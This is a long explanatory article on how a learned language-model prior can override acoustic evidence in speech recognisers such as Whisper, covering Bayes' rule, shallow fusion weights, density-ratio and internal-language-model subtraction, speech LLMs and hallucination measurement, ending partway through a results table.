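# When a learned prior overrides the evidence in front of a model

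## What does it mean for a prior to override the evidence?

Whisper is a program that turns recorded speech into text, which OpenAI released in 2022. When users set its language to Arabic and give it a completely silent recording, it writes a phrase that means "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) relays this report from Whisper's public bug tracker, along with a similar German case in which the phrase is a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF. A commenter on the tracker offered a likely reason. OpenAI trained Whisper partly on YouTube videos and their subtitles, and subtitlers often sign their work in the last caption, which often appears over music, applause or silence.

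Any model that turns an input into text draws on both evidence and a prior. The evidence is whatever in the present input favours one output over another. The prior is how likely the model finds an output before it processes the input. Speech is useful for studying the balance between them because engineers long kept the two in separate parts of the system, and because the correct transcript of silence is known to be empty. The balance also matters in practice because speech recognition models are widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports roughly 4.6 million downloads a month for one version of the Whisper model alone.

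### Bayes' rule for transcription

The classic statistical approach to speech recognition treats the speaker's words as a message that has passed through a noisy channel (a voice, a room, a microphone). The task is to work out which message most probably went in, given what came out. Write W for a sequence of words and X for the sound, cut into short frames. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, give the rule in its standard form:

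P(W|X) = P(X|W) × P(W) / P(X)

P(W) is the prior, the probability of the words before the recording is taken into account. It comes from a language model, which learns from text alone. P(X|W) is the likelihood, the probability that a person saying W would produce this sound. It comes from an acoustic model, which uses the evidence in the recording. P(W|X) is the posterior, the probability of the words given the sound, which is what a recogniser needs. P(X) is the same for every candidate transcript, so it can be ignored when comparing them, and the rule simplifies to P(W|X) is proportional to P(X|W) × P(W).

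We can compare two candidates using only ratios. Suppose a speaker says "kiss this guy", and a speech recogniser must choose between that and "kiss the sky". The sound favours "this guy" by 5 to 1, but the prior favours "the sky" by 20 to 1 because it is 20 times as common in the kind of material the language model learned from. Dividing 20 by 5 gives posterior odds of 4 to 1 for "the sky", so the recogniser writes "the sky", which is wrong.

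The recogniser can get this clip wrong without reasoning badly. Suppose speakers say "the sky" in 2,000 recordings and "this guy" in 100, and that exactly this ambiguous sound occurs in 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. That makes 40 clips of "the sky" and 10 of "this guy", all indistinguishable by ear. A recogniser that always writes "the sky" gets 10 of the 50 wrong, while one that follows the sound alone writes "this guy" every time and gets 40 wrong. Always writing "the sky" is therefore the best available policy, even though it is wrong on this clip. However, all ten errors fall on people who said the less common phrase.

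Using a prior this way is correct. The error is to give it more weight than Bayes' rule allows. If the sound in a clearer recording favours "this guy" by 50 to 1, and the prior favours "the sky" by 20 to 1, the posterior favours "this guy" by 2.5 to 1, and the recogniser should write it. But if the system in effect counts the prior twice, the prior odds become 400 to 1, and the posterior favours "the sky" by 8 to 1 despite good evidence for "this guy". Many recognisers multiply the language model's score by a language-model weight, λ, which can produce this error.

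A prior can also be weighted correctly but be wrong for the setting. The 20-to-1 figure might be accurate for song lyrics but badly wrong at a wedding. McDermott and colleagues measured such a mismatch using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model has to choose among at each step (lower is better). Their model trained on YouTube transcripts had a perplexity of 8.9 on other YouTube transcripts and 36.5 on queries to a voice search service. A model trained on voice queries reached 11.1 on those queries, with less than a tenth as much training text.

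A wrong transcript such as "the sky" could come from a reasonable guess that happened to be wrong, a prior with too much weight, or a prior learned from the wrong domain. Telling these apart requires many clips, because the transcript can be the same in all three cases. Reasonable guesses are right about as often as the model's probabilities imply. If the prior has too much weight, reducing that weight improves accuracy. If the prior comes from the wrong domain, accuracy improves when it is learned from text in the right one.

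### When the evidence runs out

As noise covers more of the words, both candidates come to explain the sound about equally well, and the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1 towards 1 to 1. At 1 to 1, the posterior odds equal the prior odds of 20 to 1. If the recording contains no words at all, the same arithmetic applies to every possible sentence and to the empty transcript. If the sound does not discriminate among them, the recogniser outputs nothing only if its prior gives the empty transcript enough probability. Zolkepli reports that Whisper's prior determines its output where acoustic evidence is weak or absent. Zolkepli also tested a version of Whisper with the opposite fault, a prior so strongly against writing anything that it dropped real speech.

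The Arabic case is more complicated because clean silence is good evidence that nobody spoke. Saying "thank you for watching" makes a noise, so P(X|W) for that sentence should be close to zero when X is silent, and a recogniser with an accurate acoustic model would write nothing, however probable the phrase was beforehand. On the commenter's account, Whisper learned from its training pairs that silence goes with a credit. That would be a wrong association between sound and text, which is a different fault from relying on a prior when the audio carries little information.

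It is hard to tell from Whisper's output which account is right, since both predict stock phrases from video subtitles. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) cut the same recordings of non-speech sounds to different lengths and found that Whisper often wrote different text for each length. This counts against the simplest version of the commenter's account, because it shows that the type of sound alone does not determine the phrase. On either account, the words come from regularities in the training data rather than from speech in the recording.

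### How a recogniser writes

Whisper has no separate acoustic model and language model. It is an end-to-end system, in which one network computes P(W|X) directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, OpenAI's own description of Whisper, set out the steps. The system cuts audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each band of frequencies carries from moment to moment. An encoder turns the spectrogram into a series of vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, using both the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written:

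P(W|X) = P(w₁|X) × P(w₂|w₁, X) × P(w₃|w₁, w₂, X) × …

Without X, that line describes an ordinary language model. Radford and colleagues accordingly call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and in training they sometimes also gave it the text of the preceding segment, hoping that it would use the context to resolve ambiguous audio. The prior is therefore still present, but it is stored in the same weights that process the evidence, so nobody can read it off directly. Once the decoder has written "thank you for", the word "watching" is probable almost regardless of the audio.

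While developing Whisper, OpenAI found a clear case of a learned prior overriding the evidence. Early models wrote plausible names for the people speaking, and the names were almost always wrong. Many transcripts in the training data name the speakers, but 30 seconds of audio is rarely enough to identify them. OpenAI removed the behaviour by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names.

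Writing token by token also changes how much probability an empty transcript needs to be chosen. If the decoder gives 10% to ending the transcript at once and no more than 5% to any single sentence, the empty transcript is the most likely one. But the sentences beginning with "Thank" might add up to 15%, making "Thank" the most likely first token. A decoder that always picks the most likely next token would then write "Thank" and could no longer output an empty transcript.

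Whisper has a way to signal silence, although accounts of it conflict. Zolkepli writes that silence is not a token the decoder can emit, but Radford and colleagues describe training the model to predict a special token for segments without speech. They also sampled those segments at a reduced rate, which should make the model assign silence a lower probability than its frequency in the source audio. Whether the token helps in practice depends on the software that runs the model. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models in production, lacks the setting that acts on the no-speech probability.

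Other recognisers have no decoder of this kind. One common design uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which labels each short stretch of audio with a character or a blank, then merges neighbouring repeats and drops the blanks, so that "s, s, blank, k, y, y" becomes "sky". Each label does not depend on the labels already output, so the system is not completing a half-written sentence. The network still learns something about which sounds go together, because it takes in the surrounding audio.

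The errors look different as a result. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025), a comparison of speech recognisers for a Ghanaian language, gives the example of the biblical name "Nebukadnezar". Whisper turned it into "Neburankan", which could pass for a name, while a CTC model produced "NebukaX", which a proofreader would notice is wrong.

Raj and Conway (2026), in *BlasBench*, give a starker pair of transcripts from Irish, which is not on Whisper's list of languages. When a speaker reads a sentence about a bomb going off outside the governor-general's office, Whisper writes "thank you for listening and have a good day", while a CTC model writes misspelt Irish that follows the sounds from start to finish. The comparison favours CTC because volunteers had trained that model further on Irish recordings, so part of the gap must come from the training rather than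 the design. Another of their examples shows that evidence can reach the decoder and still be overridden. For an Irish sentence that mentions Addenbrooke's hospital in Cambridge, Whisper writes English that keeps "Cambridge" but changes the hospital's name to "edinburghs".

A prior can still help. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, compares CTC models with versions that have a decoder in the style of a language model, and the versions with the decoder perform much better. Not all of the improvement comes from the prior, because the CTC models often picked the wrong alphabet, while the others could take the name of the language as an extra input.

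### What word error rate counts and misses

The standard score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate, or WER. It is the number of words the recogniser substitutes, deletes or inserts relative to a reference transcript, usually a human one, divided by the number of words in the reference. The number of insertions has no upper limit, so WER can exceed 100%. On one Irish test set, Raj and Conway measured 588% for a Whisper version, of which 491 points were insertions. Every CTC model in their comparison had fewer than 10 points of insertions and made mostly substitution errors. The breakdown is more informative than the total because a decoder that continues without support from the audio tends to add words.

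Word error rate (WER) alone can hide whether a reader can recover what the speaker said. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of older Dutch people talking to a health chatbot. When one participant said "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), a Whisper model wrote "bedankt voor het kijken" ("thank you for watching"), from which nobody could recover the original. When another said "goedemiddag" ("good afternoon"), a CTC model wrote "goede midda", which any Dutch reader can correct. Both transcripts have a WER of 200%. The first has two substitutions and two insertions against a two-word reference, and the second has one of each against a single word.

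A low WER doesn't rule out invented words either. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recogniser errors marked by human annotators, found them in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, the equivalent of one wrong word in sixteen. Radford and colleagues object that WER can also overstate errors, because it counts harmless differences in format as errors. On several datasets, tidying up the text before scoring cut the rate by as much as half.

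The score is undefined for silence, because the reference has no words and the formula divides by zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts any text in the transcript of audio without speech as an error.

### Mishearing, hallucination, looping, confabulation

A single transcript can contain both garbled speech and invented text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an interview recording in which the speaker says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", which matches nothing in the recording. When the researchers ran the same audio again some weeks later, the added sentence was replaced by a different invented instruction, about egg wash.

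In speech recognition, a mishearing is an output that differs from the speech but sounds similar, such as "this guy" for "the sky". A hallucination consists of transcribed words with no phonetic counterpart in the audio. HALAS gave its annotators essentially this definition and told them to judge by ear, ignoring the reference transcript. Their initial labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), so people can apply the distinction in practice.

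Looping means repeating a word or phrase more times than the speaker said it. Barański and colleagues give the example "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York". Researchers disagree on how to classify it. Their 2025 study counts it as a type of hallucination, while HALAS has separate tags for loops of words that someone spoke and loops of words that nobody spoke.

A prior can cause mishearings as well as hallucinations, so the two terms don't match up with the evidence and the prior in Bayes' rule. In the 20-to-1 example, the prior caused a mishearing when the recogniser wrote "the sky" for "this guy". *OWLS* (2025), a study of speech models of different sizes, produced such errors on purpose by playing models foreign speech labelled as English. For an Afrikaans sentence that starts "Vir daardie rede" ("for that reason"), one model's output began "The door of the red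 house was fatty". The output roughly follows the sounds of the Afrikaans, but the model's English prior turned them into English words.

Another problem with the word "hallucination" is that people also use it for any falsehood from a chatbot. Barański and colleagues argue in the 2025 study that the term suits systems that misperceive an input signal, such as speech or image recognisers, and that "confabulation" is usually the better analogy for language models. In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. Applied to models, it can mean fluent output that the input does not support and that follows from regularities learned in training. The subtitle credit over Arabic silence fits both words. A burst of unrelated syllables over traffic noise would be a hallucination in the annotators' sense, but hardly a confabulation. A chatbot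 that invents a court case has confabulated without misperceiving anything, since it had no recording or picture in front of it.

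## How much weight should a recogniser give to a language model?

An end-to-end recogniser learns its prior from the transcripts in its training data, and transcribed speech is scarce compared with ordinary text. Engineers therefore often add an external language model, which has learned from text alone. The most common way to combine the two is shallow fusion, which gives each candidate transcript W of a recording X the score

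log P(W|X) + λ log P(W) + β|W|

The first term is the recogniser's log probability for the transcript. The second is the external language model's log probability for it, multiplied by the language-model weight λ. At λ = 0 the language model has no effect. In the third term, |W| is the transcript's length in tokens and β is a length reward. Each extra token multiplies a transcript's probability by a number below 1, so a language model is biased towards short transcripts, and β offsets this.

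*A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition* (Toshniwal, Kannan et al., 2018) tested shallow fusion against two more elaborate methods. Deep fusion joins the internal states of a trained recogniser and a trained language model. Cold fusion trains the recogniser from the start with the language model attached. Shallow fusion did best in ordinary decoding on telephone conversations, voice search and dictation, with a tuned λ of 0.2 on the telephone data. Shallow fusion also lets anyone change λ without retraining.

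### Where the output flips

Logarithms turn the product of odds in Bayes' rule into a sum, which makes the effect of λ easy to calculate. In the "kiss the sky" example, the sound favours "this guy" by 5 to 1, a log-odds of 1.61, and the language model favours "the sky" by 20 to 1, a log-odds of 3.00. Suppose for now that the recogniser's own score reflects only the sound, and that both phrases have the same number of tokens, so that β cancels. The fused score then favours "this guy" as long as 3.00 × λ is less than 1.61, so the output changes to "the sky" when λ rises above about 0.54.

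If noise cuts the acoustic odds to 1.5 to 1, their log falls to 0.41 and the output changes at λ = 0.14. A recogniser with λ fixed at 0.3 would therefore transcribe the clear clip as "this guy" and the noisy one as "the sky".

On the same supposition, Bayes' rule requires λ = 1. But an end-to-end recogniser's P(W|X) already includes a prior of its own, the internal language model. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, write the consequence out. Leaving aside β and the constant P(X), the shallow-fusion score becomes

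log P(X|W) + log P_internal(W) + λ log P_external(W)

The internal model's weight is fixed at 1, so any λ above 0 adds to a prior that is already there and reduces the relative weight of the sound. In the clearer recording, the sound favours "this guy" by 50 to 1. The output would change to "the sky" at λ = 1.31 if the recogniser had no prior of its own, but at λ = 0.31 if its internal language model already favoured "the sky" by 20 to 1.

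### Why older recognisers used a large weight

Older recognisers had a separate acoustic model and no internal language model to double-count, so λ = 1 should have been the right weight. In practice, engineers multiplied the language model's log-probability by a much larger factor, called the language model scale. *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010) describes this scale as a feature of all practical recognition systems of the time.

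The usual explanation for the scaling factor is an assumption in the acoustic model. Those systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states that each produce frames of sound, and which assume that the frames are independent of one another once the states are known. *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) calls this assumption obviously incorrect and the most appealing explanation for the factor.

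Suppose a vowel lasts for ten frames and each frame favours one word over another by 1.2 to 1. If the frames were independent, the vowel would favour that word by 1.2 to the tenth power, or 6.2 to 1. If they were copies of one another, the odds would still be 1.2 to 1. Real frames fall in between, so an acoustic model that treats them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Multiplying the language model's score by ten has the same effect on the ranking of transcripts as dividing the acoustic score by ten.

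*Calibration of Phone Likelihoods* also reports two rival explanations for a large λ. The documentation of one toolkit, SPRAAK, attributes this to describing each frame with 39 numbers where about 10 would do, which raises the acoustic likelihoods to roughly their fourth power. Other researchers argue that two models estimated from different sources of knowledge need a scaling factor. On any of these accounts, a large λ did not mean that the prior dominated, because the value of λ is informative only relative to the scores it balances.

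### Tuning λ on voice search

McDermott and colleagues measured the effect of changing λ. Their recogniser was a transducer, an end-to-end design that steps through the audio like a CTC model but also uses the tokens it has already output. They trained it on about 190,000 hours of YouTube audio and tested it on voice search queries. They trained the external language model on 21 million transcribed queries.

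They tuned λ and β on about 7,500 queries and reported final results on a separate set of similar size. With β at 0.40, the word error rate on the tuning set was 15.84% at λ = 0.15, fell to 14.83% at 0.25 and rose to 16.81% at 0.45. λ and β have to be tuned together, because a higher λ strengthens the language model's penalty on length, which then needs a larger reward β to offset it. With β at 0.70, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.35 lowered the error rate from 15.38% to 14.87%, whereas the same increase raised it with β at 0.40.

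The final results separate the kinds of error. The table also includes the density-ratio method, explained below. All error figures are percentages.

| Method | λ | WER | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | none | 17.5 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Shallow fusion | 0.3 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Density ratio, one shared weight | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
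| Density ratio, two weights | 0.6 added, 0.5 subtracted | 12.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Shallow fusion lowered the overall error rate entirely by reducing substitutions. A better prior should help there, because it chooses between words that sound alike. But deletions rose from 3.9% to 4.6% despite a length reward of 0.6, so the system dropped more of the words people had spoken, and readers of the transcript have no sign that they are missing.

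### Dividing out the old prior

The density-ratio method tries to replace the recogniser's prior instead of adding to it. McDermott and colleagues derive it by applying Bayes' rule twice. In the domain where the recogniser was trained,

P_train(X|W) = P_train(W|X) × P_train(X) / P_train(W)

The same equation holds in the target domain, with "target" in place of "train". Now assume that the same words produce the same sounds in both domains, so that P_train(X|W) = P_target(X|W). Setting the two right-hand sides equal, and dropping the P(X) terms as before, gives

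P_target(W|X) ∝ P_train(W|X) × P_target(W) / P_train(W)

The recogniser supplies the first factor. A language model trained on text from the target domain supplies P_target(W), and another trained on the recogniser's training transcripts supplies P_train(W).

Suppose the recogniser learned from song lyrics and its posterior favours "the sky" by 4 to 1, as in the original example. Dividing out the 20-to-1 prior for "the sky" leaves the 5-to-1 evidence for "this guy". If "this guy" is ten times as common as "the sky" in wedding speeches, multiplying by the new prior gives odds of 50 to 1 for "this guy".

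On voice search, the method reduced the word error rate from 17.5% to 12.5%, while shallow fusion reduced it to 14.5%. The method needed no extra length reward. When the two language models shared one weight, the best β was −0.3, the same as for the recogniser alone, probably because the models penalise length by similar amounts and the penalties cancel when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

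### Why the best weight was not 1

The derivation implies that both language models should have a weight of 1. In the tuning experiments with one shared weight and β at −0.30, the error rate was 18.04% at a weight of 0, 13.09% at 0.5 and 16.31% at 1. Using a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 would have lost most of the improvement.

McDermott and colleagues call the need for weights a clear weakness of the method. They suggest that weights may be needed because one of their assumptions fails, or because the recogniser's internal language model is weaker than the separate one they subtracted. If it is weaker, subtracting the separate model in full would remove preferences that the recogniser never learned.

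Zheng, An and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *An Empirical Study of Language Model Integration for Transducer based Speech Recognition* by subtracting a deliberately weak model, which predicted each token from only the one before it. The model kept only the 20,000 most frequent pairs and took up about 250 kilobytes. On English audiobooks it did as well as a neural model, with an average word error rate of 3.01% against 3.00%. When they moved a recogniser from one Chinese dataset to another, the weak model did better, with a character error rate of 4.95% against 5.28%. Its best weight there was 0.375, against 0.125 for the neural model.

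These results support the idea that the recogniser's internal language model is weak, but a weight of 0.375 is still far from 1. A weak internal model also does not explain why McDermott and colleagues had to reduce the weight of the target-domain model to 0.6, since the derivation gives that model a weight of 1 however weak the recogniser's own prior is. Differences between YouTube audio and voice queries could contribute, and so could overconfident language models. Tuning a weight to minimise errors compensates for all these problems together, so we cannot tell from the tuned value which one is responsible.

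The appropriate weight depends on how much the recogniser has already learned about the target domain. McDermott and colleagues trained their YouTube recogniser further on increasing amounts of transcribed voice search audio, then retuned the weights. For the density ratio, the table gives the version with one shared weight.

| Voice search audio (hours) | WER alone | WER, shallow fusion | Best λ, shallow fusion | WER, density ratio | Best weight, density ratio |
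|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| 21,000 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.1 |

As the recogniser learned the new domain's prior from its own training, it had less to gain from an external one. Ten hours of audio brought the error rate to 12.5%, the same rate that the best version of the density ratio reached without any.

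When the training and target domains are the same, the two priors in the density ratio are equal and cancel, so the formula predicts no gain. Yet shallow fusion reduced Zheng and colleagues' average error rate on audiobooks from 3.81% to 3.04%. Their external language model was trained on 800 million words, far more than the recogniser's transcripts contained, so it could estimate the same prior more accurately.

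### Estimating the internal language model

A separate model trained on the same transcripts is only a stand-in for the recogniser's own prior. In principle, averaging the recogniser's predictions over every possible recording would give that prior, but there are far too many recordings. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces the encoder's contribution with zeros and lets the rest of the network predict each token from the preceding text alone. This approximation is justified if the network roughly adds separate contributions from sound and text before turning them into probabilities.

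During decoding, the system makes each prediction with and without the sound, then subtracts a fraction of the log-probability without sound from the log-probability with it. Contrastive decoding applies the same subtraction to other kinds of model.

Meng and colleagues trained a transducer on 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft services and tested it on audiobooks. The transducer alone had a word error rate of 8.97%. The rate fell to 7.53% with shallow fusion, 6.74% with the density ratio and 6.36% with the internal language model subtracted. On dictation similar to the training data, the corresponding rates were 16.16%, 15.77%, 15.64% and 14.70%.

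The tuned weights on dictation are the clearest sign of double-counting. With shallow fusion, the best weight for the external model was 0.03, but it rose to 0.26 when the system also subtracted the internal language model with a weight of 0.20. The external model had useful information, but the recogniser could use little of it while its own prior was at full strength.

One objection is that the internal language model may not be a separate part of the network. Meng and colleagues measured perplexity on text from the training domain and got 30.1 for a separately trained language model and 99.4 for the transducer's internal model. They also tested a second recogniser, whose attention-based decoder consults the encoder's output at every step. Its internal model scored 796.7, compared with about 4,000 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. They concluded that this decoder needs the encoder's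 input to model language well. When that input is zeroed, the decoder's output may therefore reflect damage to the network rather than the prior it normally uses.

Subtracting this poor estimate still reduced the attention-based recogniser's error rate on audiobooks, from 5.33% with shallow fusion to 4.87%. An inaccurate estimate of the prior can evidently capture enough of the unwanted preferences to be useful.

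Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, add that replacing the encoder's output with zeros is sensible in the training domain, where that output probably averages about zero, but that the estimate can become unpredictable on speech from other domains. Their results do not fit this pattern neatly. When a model trained on audiobooks was tested on TED talks, subtraction lowered the error rate from 12.6% to 12.2%. In the training domain, where the estimate should be most reliable, subtraction made no difference on English audiobooks and slightly worsened results in Chinese and Japanese, probably because there was less mismatch to correct. It also made decoding take nearly twice as long.

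Lei and colleagues shifted the balance towards the sound by adding a second acoustic model with its own weight. If the two acoustic models agree, giving the new one a weight of 1 doubles the acoustic score, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight of both language models. In a system that already used an external language model, adding the second acoustic model reduced the error rate on queries to a virtual assistant from 3.63% to 3.11%, and the gains were generally larger for queries with rarer words. The extra weight on the sound accounts for only part of the improvement, because the added model came with a pronunciation dictionary, which gave the system new information about unusual names.

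### Training with the language model in place

A λ tuned on one kind of speech can raise the error rate on another. Meng, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion*, tuned shallow fusion on phone calls and then used the same weight on five other kinds of recording. Adding the language model lowered the error rate on calls from 8.37% to 7.74% but raised it on meetings from 16.07% to 18.99%. The average over all six sets rose from 11.43% to 11.78%. Tuning the weight separately for each set lowered the average to 11.00%.

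Tuning the weights for each set requires transcribed examples of every kind of speech the system will handle. Meng, Wu and colleagues instead fixed the weights in advance and trained the recogniser to work with them. For each training clip, the combined system listed its best candidate transcripts. Training then made the recogniser assign less probability to candidates with more word errors than the list's average and more to those with fewer.

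With shallow fusion in training and a fixed λ of 0.25, the average error rate was 11.07%, but the rate on meetings, 17.54%, was still worse than with no language model. Adding internal-language-model subtraction to training lowered the average to 10.43% and improved every set, with meetings at 15.87%. Training the recogniser with a fixed balance therefore worked better than using subtraction without such training and tuning the weights for each set, which gave an average of 10.69%.

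### Speech LLMs

In a speech LLM, a speech encoder turns the recording into vectors, and a large language model takes them as input and writes the transcript. The prior comes from the language model's pretraining on vast amounts of text. The basic design has no λ, so the balance depends on training with transcribed speech, which determines how strongly the language model's predictions depend on the encoder's vectors.

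In *LLMs and Speech*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) compared this design with shallow fusion of a CTC recogniser and the same language model. After training on 25,000 hours of speech, shallow fusion had the lower word error rate at every model size on test data from the same source. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the rates were 5.73% for shallow fusion and 6.13% for the speech LLM. On a public leaderboard with more varied recordings, the speech LLM had the lower average error rate, mainly because it did better on speech unlike the training data. One possible explanation is that a fixed λ transfers poorly between domains, as it did from phone calls to meetings, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

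A small language model trained on speech transcripts can be a better prior for speech than a much larger one trained on general text. Schmitt and colleagues measured the perplexity of several models on the test transcripts, where lower is better. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 131 as downloaded, while a 0.4-billion-parameter model trained only on the speech data's transcripts scored 73. Further training on those transcripts brought the large model down to 45. The general text it had learned from did not match how people talk in these recordings or how transcribers write it down.

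Engineers can also give the audio more weight in a speech LLM by adding a CTC model's score during decoding. For the smallest model that Schmitt and colleagues tested, this reduced deletions from 1.53% to 1.17% and insertions from 1.59% to 1.16%, while substitutions rose slightly. Most of the insertions came from looping, often in one or a few recordings. The overall gain was much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose error rate fell from 6.13% to 6.05%, with no drop in insertions.

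One can also put λ back, and even a recogniser built on a large language model can gain from an explicit prior for the right domain. Futami and Kawahara (2026), in *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a speech LLM on audiobooks and tested it on company earnings calls. Its error rate was 11.2% alone, 9.1% with shallow fusion of a language model trained on earnings-call text, and 9.0% with the density ratio.

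Running a second large model at every step is slow, so Futami and Kawahara also tried merging the two models. Both were built from the same pretrained language model, with different learned changes to its weights. They multiplied the language model's changes by a coefficient and added them to the recogniser's, which produced a single model that ran at the original speed. This reduced the error rate only to 10.6%. In their Japanese experiments, raising the coefficient too far made recognition collapse. The coefficient also alters how the model processes sound, whereas λ changes only the relative weight of the two scores.

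### Dividing the work between encoder and language model

Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, ask which part of a speech LLM resolves the uncertainty about what someone said. They use three measures of the encoder's output:

- how widely its information is spread across different dimensions, with a lower value meaning a more compressed representation
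- how much information about speech sounds a simple linear method could recover from it
- how much information about meaning such a method could recover beyond what the speech sounds already explain

Xie and colleagues identify two ways training can go wrong. In FireRedASR, joint training with the language model made the encoder's output more compressed, but the output carried less accessible information about sounds and more about meaning. They interpret this as the encoder learning linguistic shortcuts at the expense of the audio. If they are right, the prior can distort the evidence before the language model receives it, and adjusting the language model's weight afterwards would not restore what the encoder had lost. In Voxtral, which uses Whisper's encoder, joint training changed the measures very little. Its encoder left more of the uncertainty about sounds for the language model to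 resolve, which is not what a language model does best.

Their remedy is to train in stages. The encoder first learns to identify phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish words. While that training continues, the language model trains on the output of frozen snapshots of the encoder, with newer snapshots replacing older ones. The language model can therefore adapt to the encoder without altering it. The two parts train together only after this stage.

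Removing the snapshot stage raised the error rate on Chinese dialects from 10.42% to 11.47%. It also raised the hallucination rate from 0.261% to 0.356% on recordings that mix Chinese and English, and from 0.122% to 0.198% on dialects. Xie and colleagues counted a transcript as hallucinated only if it was more than 50% longer than the reference and shared no words with it. This definition misses an invented sentence attached to an otherwise correct transcript. The counts can also be very small. On English, the rate was 0.007% with the stage and 0.014% without it, which could be one clip versus two in a test set of about 14,000.

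The measures are harder to interpret. During Xie and colleagues' own phoneme training, accessible information about sounds fell and information about meaning rose, which is the pattern they treat as a warning sign in FireRedASR. They attribute their own result to the sparse encoder output that CTC training produces. That may be correct, but it means the measures alone cannot show whether a change is harmful. The experiment that removed the snapshot stage is better evidence because it changed the training and measured the transcripts.

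### Smaller language models as decoders

If a strong prior causes invented words, a smaller language model might produce fewer of them. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioSLM, a recogniser built around a language model with 135 million parameters. It has added layers that give the decoder direct access to the audio at each level of the network, and a CTC component that indicates which parts of the audio matter. Compared with a plain speech LLM that used the same small language model, AudioSLM reduced insertions from 3.69% to 0.74% and the paper's measure of hallucination from 52.01% to 8.69%. The improvement therefore came from the stronger connection to the audio, not from the decoder's size.

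Yan and colleagues enlarged the language model inside AudioSLM from 135 million parameters to 360 million and then 1.7 billion. The word error rate on clean speech fell from 6.58% to 5.79% and then 4.69%, but the hallucination measure rose from 8.69% to 10.64% and then 12.76%. They attribute the rise to the stronger priors of larger models.

The hallucination rate needs caution. It is defined as the number of hallucinated words divided by the number of words in the reference, with hallucinated words treated as a kind of insertion. On that definition it could never exceed the insertion rate, yet the plain model has a hallucination rate of 52.01% and an insertion rate of 3.69%. If the rate is really some share of the errors, it could rise with model size because other errors fell faster, even if the larger models invented fewer words in total.

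Yan and colleagues also examined the plain model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The deeper layers gave substantial weight to the audio for correct words, but for invented words nearly all the weight in every layer went to text. This fits the idea that the decoder was continuing its own sentence and making little use of the recording. Disabling the attention layers changed the probability of invented words more than disabling the other main layers did, but that result is less specific because the plain model's attention layers carry audio as well as text.

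## How often does the prior decide what is heard in real speech?

A correct transcript does not show whether the recogniser got each word from the audio or predicted it from context. If a speaker mumbles the end of "the United Kingdom", the recogniser can predict "Kingdom" from the words before it, and word error rate counts the word as correct. To tell which happened, researchers need inputs for which the audio and the context would lead to different outputs. Three studies from 2026 try this. One plays unfamiliar phrases that sound like familiar ones, another erases the sound of a single word, and the third uses recordings whose official transcripts are wrong.

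### Familiar phrases and their sound-alikes

A mondegreen is a misheard phrase that sounds like the original but means something else, such as "kiss this guy" for "kiss the sky". *MondegreensEval* (Kang, 2026) contains 190 pairs of a familiar phrase and its mondegreen, 114 from song lyrics, 41 from conversation and 35 from prayers. A text-to-speech program read every phrase in the same synthetic voice, and Kang also made copies with white noise added.

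Kang plays the mondegreen to the recogniser and checks whether it writes the familiar phrase. An output counts as a confusion if it is closer in spelling to the familiar phrase than to the mondegreen, and less than 0.5 away from the familiar phrase on a scale where 0 means identical. The second condition excludes garbled output that resembles neither. Kang tested five sizes of Whisper and, for comparison, wav2vec2, a CTC model with no text-writing decoder.

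The table gives the percentage of mondegreens that each model confused. At 5 dB the speech has about three times the power of the noise, and at −5 dB the ratio is reversed.

| Model | Clean | 5 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
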